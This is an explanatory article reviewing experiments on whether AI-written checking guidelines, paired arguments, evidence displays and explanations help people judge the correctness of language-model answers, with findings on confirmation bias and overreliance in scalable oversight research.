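Lists of typical AI phrases go out of date because they describe one generation of models. Writing new guidelines for each answer would avoid this problem, and a language model can do so in seconds. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested in *Confirmation Bias* whether such guidelines help people decide if a model's answer is correct. Their work is part of research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

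### Six guidelines for every answer

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer judged 48 questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They went through the same steps for every question:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
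2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also read six guidelines that GPT-4 had written for checking that particular answer.
3. They revised their estimate.
4. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

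*Confirmation bias* by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), the longer version of the paper, gives the example of a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the first, claiming that the verb in the second meant "scream". The guidelines for checking this answer were questions to research, each with a priority. The high-priority questions were about the exact meaning of the two verbs, and the low-priority ones were about idioms and better translations. A person could look up a verb in a dictionary, but many of the other guidelines in the study would have taken much longer to follow.

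### Accuracy with and without the guidelines

The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant's final estimate favoured it.

| Participants | With guidelines | Without guidelines | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The published standard deviations suggest that the guidelines could have raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point, or half a question in 48. This makes the null result more informative than many others in research on guidance, which come from samples too small to rule out a useful benefit.

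In the first wave, people with the guidelines did worse by roughly one question each. Between the waves, the researchers changed the pay and the instructions. Everyone earned $17.50 per question, but only people in the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. People in the first wave who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking GPT-4's specific claims, while those in the second wave did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that these changes may have led people both with and without the guidelines to research more thoroughly, and so hidden any harm from the guidelines. This is possible, but the guidelines' effects in the two waves differ by less than two standard errors, so the difference may be due to chance.

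The participants' probability estimates are also weak evidence that the guidelines did harm. In a planned secondary analysis, estimates for the right answer improved less among people with guidelines (p = 0.010). A simpler comparison of each person's average improvement found a similar gap, but with p = 0.09. The secondary analysis allowed people to differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

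The researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that separated GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. People with guidelines moved towards its wrong answers as much as people without them, but moved less towards its right answers (p = 0.028). If this result holds up, the guidelines made people more doubtful of good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. Ten more people, recruited separately, did the research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. With so few people, the true average could be eight or nine points higher or lower. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

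The standard deviation was 12 points among these ten and 4 points among people who saw GPT-4's answers without guidelines. Someone who accepted every answer would score exactly 75%, so one would expect the narrower spread if most people usually deferred to GPT-4. Its answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

### More confidence in wrong answers

Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research than before it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People showing automation bias usually check too little, but these participants spent about 20 minutes checking, which seems to have reinforced their initial belief.

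Some participants said they had found nothing against the answer. One was willing to call a wrong answer 100% certain because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another didn't understand a legal question well enough to decide and went with GPT-4 because it was usually right.

Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence that it is right, but often weak evidence. In an invented example, a checker begins 75% sure of an AI's answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. Her searches turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, her odds after a search that finds nothing should be

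3 × 0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 3.9,

or a confidence of 79%. After a contradiction they should be 3 × 0.10 / 0.30 = 1, or 50%. Her average confidence in wrong answers is then

0.70 × 79% + 0.30 × 50% ≈ 71%,

which is lower than the 75% she started with. A checker who weighs the evidence correctly should therefore become less sure of wrong answers on average, even if most of her searches find nothing. The participants became surer of them.

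One likely reason is that participants gave too much weight to minor confirmations. GPT-4's answers contained several claims, and an answer can reach a wrong conclusion even when most of its claims are true. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims.

The web may also have misled people directly. GPT-4 learned largely from online text, so it may have failed on questions where online sources are confusing or incomplete. People researching those questions might have made the same mistakes without ever seeing its answers. The ten unaided participants' accuracy on the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong could help to test this by showing how far research alone misleads people.

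### Why the guidelines didn't help

The guidelines were not very good. For each of the twelve wrong answers, a specialist judged which of the six guidelines would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The specialist picked at least one in every case, but on average only 39% of them. Among the guidelines that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A participant who divided the 20 minutes equally among all six would have had a little over three minutes for each and spent about 12 minutes on unhelpful ones.

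The participants also lacked knowledge of the subjects. A lay person can find a rule of evidence online without being able to tell whether one of its exceptions applies. But the two unaided people who scored around 90% show that the web contained enough information to answer most of the questions. The others may have lacked skill in searching and interpreting, which a list of questions doesn't supply.

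Some participants may have followed the guidelines mechanically. One described researching each guideline to see whether the findings agreed with GPT-4, reasoning that any mismatch could mean a wrong answer. This approach is sensible, but it fails if none of the guidelines the person manages to research concerns the actual mistake. GPT-4 wrote both the answer and the guidelines, so the guidelines may have tended to miss the same things as the answer.

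The data only partly separate these explanations. Confirmation bias and missing knowledge affected both groups, so they can explain why people accepted wrong answers but not, by themselves, why people with guidelines did no better than people without them. Weak guidelines and mechanical compliance could explain that. To distinguish them, researchers could give some participants guidelines written by specialists. If accuracy still didn't improve, the quality of GPT-4's guidelines could not be the main problem. Participants' screen recordings could also show whether those who worked through every guideline did worse than those who chose among them, although these participants might differ in other ways too.

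The specialists' ratings are also limited because they covered only the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, while the clearest sign of harm came from the questions it got right. Guidelines that prompted people to look for problems with a correct answer may have made them doubt it.

### Deferring when unsure

Recchia and colleagues expected more from human checking partly because of an influential earlier experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. They did better than unaided people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that questioning strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had helped.

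Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on exam questions from the MMLU collection, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. The researchers suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

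This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone evaluating a single AI answer. Suppose that people feel they know the answer to a share s of the questions. On those questions they are right with probability h and the model is right with probability m. The gain over the model alone is then

s(h − m).

If people know the answers to 30% of the questions and are right on 95% of those, while the model is right on 70% of them, the gain is 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 7.5 percentage points. The gain falls to zero once the model is also right on 95% of them. A result that depended on this strategy would therefore disappear as models became more knowledgeable, which is when oversight would matter most.

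The reanalysis makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. People probably ask more about hard questions, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The strategy also can't explain the other half of Bowman's result, which came from questions about long stories. Participants had only five minutes and couldn't read a whole story, so they had little knowledge of their own to use. On those questions, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy.

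### Arguments for both answers

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues ran a smaller one with questions people would rarely know the answer to. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which had got one of the four wrong when asked directly. Everyone received written advice based on the strategies from Bowman's experiment, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer. Half also had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers before starting to chat.

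| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before using the model | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants did not beat the model even with the strategies, but they all received them, so the experiment can't show whether the strategies helped. Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy. But people who had read them were more often right when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication. The result is still more encouraging than any from the research guidelines. An argument for the other answer gives readers a specific alternative, whereas a list of things to check requires them to imagine how the answer could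 be wrong.

Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

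### Evidence without a verdict

In the main experiment, everyone read GPT-4's conclusion before doing any research. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has tested what happens when an assistant shows people only part of its work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, was accurate. The workers could also label a sentence as unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. They could say that they couldn't confidently judge a sentence, but the instructions asked them to avoid this.

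The assistant was another AI model that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the measure of its confidence. Its verdicts were right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help.

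The assistant was much less reliable when its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of these 280 sentences, while a majority vote of unaided workers was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore gave these sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Because the AI's confidence determines when to ask a person, nobody has to identify the doubtful cases themselves.

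Jain and colleagues then tested nine versions of the assistant's output, with about 72 people in each group and another group without help. The table gives the main results on the 280 doubtful sentences, compared with people working alone:

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No detectable change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
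| Verdict | More accurate | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| All of these and confidence | More accurate (84%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. The version with reasoning and a verdict helped most when the assistant was right, but people who used it did worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The opposing cases resembled the paired arguments in Recchia's smaller experiment, but here they made no detectable difference.

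Everyone who used the assistant saw warnings in several places. One said that "some claims might be missing, and the summary and evidence could be misleading". Another said that quotations came from the web page but might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A third, shown with any verdict, said that the verdict was a prediction and could be incorrect. The researchers hoped the warnings would make people more critical, but they varied only what the assistant displayed. The experiments therefore can't show whether the warnings helped, only that people still over-relied on some versions of the assistant after reading them.

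These results suggest why the research guidelines may have had little chance of helping. Recchia's participants saw GPT-4's reasoning and conclusion together, much like the versions that misled people in Google DeepMind's study. Guidelines might work better if people received them with the question and saw the answer only after doing their research.

### When the raters got better

In a further round, people judged the doubtful sentences with the help of the search results and quotations. Combining their majority vote with the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when people had no help. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and many of the workers had done the task since.

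A third wave shows how much practice could matter. Unaided workers from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, though some of the gain may reflect weaker workers dropping out. The quotations no longer helped workers on the doubtful sentences (p = 0.647), and the version with the reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were alone (p = 0.004).

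The practised workers were better at the task but did worse with the full output than without it, so skilled people may not always be able to use or ignore an AI's advice safely. They had less to gain from the assistant on sentences where it was often wrong. An organisation that uses new staff to test a way of presenting AI advice may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

### Documents one click away

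Evidence only helps people who look at it, and in earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. In the study, 208 online workers checked eight claims each. For each claim, they saw a verdict of true or false from a small language model, a certainty percentage and two buttons that opened short extracts from the documents behind the verdict. They had at most five minutes per claim.

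Far more people looked. In all, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The verdict was wrong on half of the claims. Three randomly assigned groups saw different explanations:

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
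| Reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| All groups | 73.4% | 35.7% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, but it did affect how much they read. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations evidently replaced some of the reading, even though the documents were just as easy to open. The experiment is part of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which notes the risk that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

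The 35.7% figure is not the rate at which people believed false claims. Those who rejected a verdict didn't have to find the right answer, and choosing more research had no downside for them. In real work, where somebody has to do that research, people might accept more wrong verdicts. Everyone also received the same instructions to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable and to disregard what they already knew. Both instructions probably made the documents more influential than they would be elsewhere.

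A trial run suggests that the wording of the question also matters. Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true. The first three testers mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted people to engage with the AI, so they added the time limit and instead asked people whether to use the AI's verdict. Two further testers then paid it more attention. Five testers are too few to prove much, but an organisation that wants independent judgements could try the original question.

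### What older models can show about newer ones

Recchia's experiments used GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models would probably answer many more of the questions correctly, so the 73% and 74% figures are weak evidence of how accurate people would be with a current model. The results on how people respond to a well-argued answer from a system they believe is usually right seem more likely to apply to newer models. People could well defer more as the system's record improves.

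As models improve, guidelines are also less likely to produce a net gain, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. Small losses on right answers, like the one Recchia and colleagues may have detected, would then greatly reduce any net gain.

The errors that remain in a stronger model's answers may also be harder to find. The model may contradict itself less often and make mistakes on questions where fewer people know enough to object. Non-experts checking specialist answers would have little to rely on besides the model's argument and whatever they could find online.

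Newer models may write much better guidelines. Only 39% of the guidelines GPT-4 wrote for questions it got wrong were likely to help, and a model that could identify the weakest step in an argument would give people a better place to start. The experiment is good evidence that mediocre guidelines don't help lay readers who have already seen the answer, but it doesn't show that good guidelines would fail, or that they would fail with lawyers and surgeons. Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and settings they tested, and suggest that confirmation bias may be weaker when experts judge the answers.

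If a stronger model wrote both the answer and the guidelines for checking it, the guidelines might be least useful for the mistakes people still need to catch. The model could often correct the mistakes it detected before anyone saw the answer, so the remaining mistakes would tend to be ones it had missed. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's guidelines with guidelines from a different model and from a specialist on the same wrong answers.
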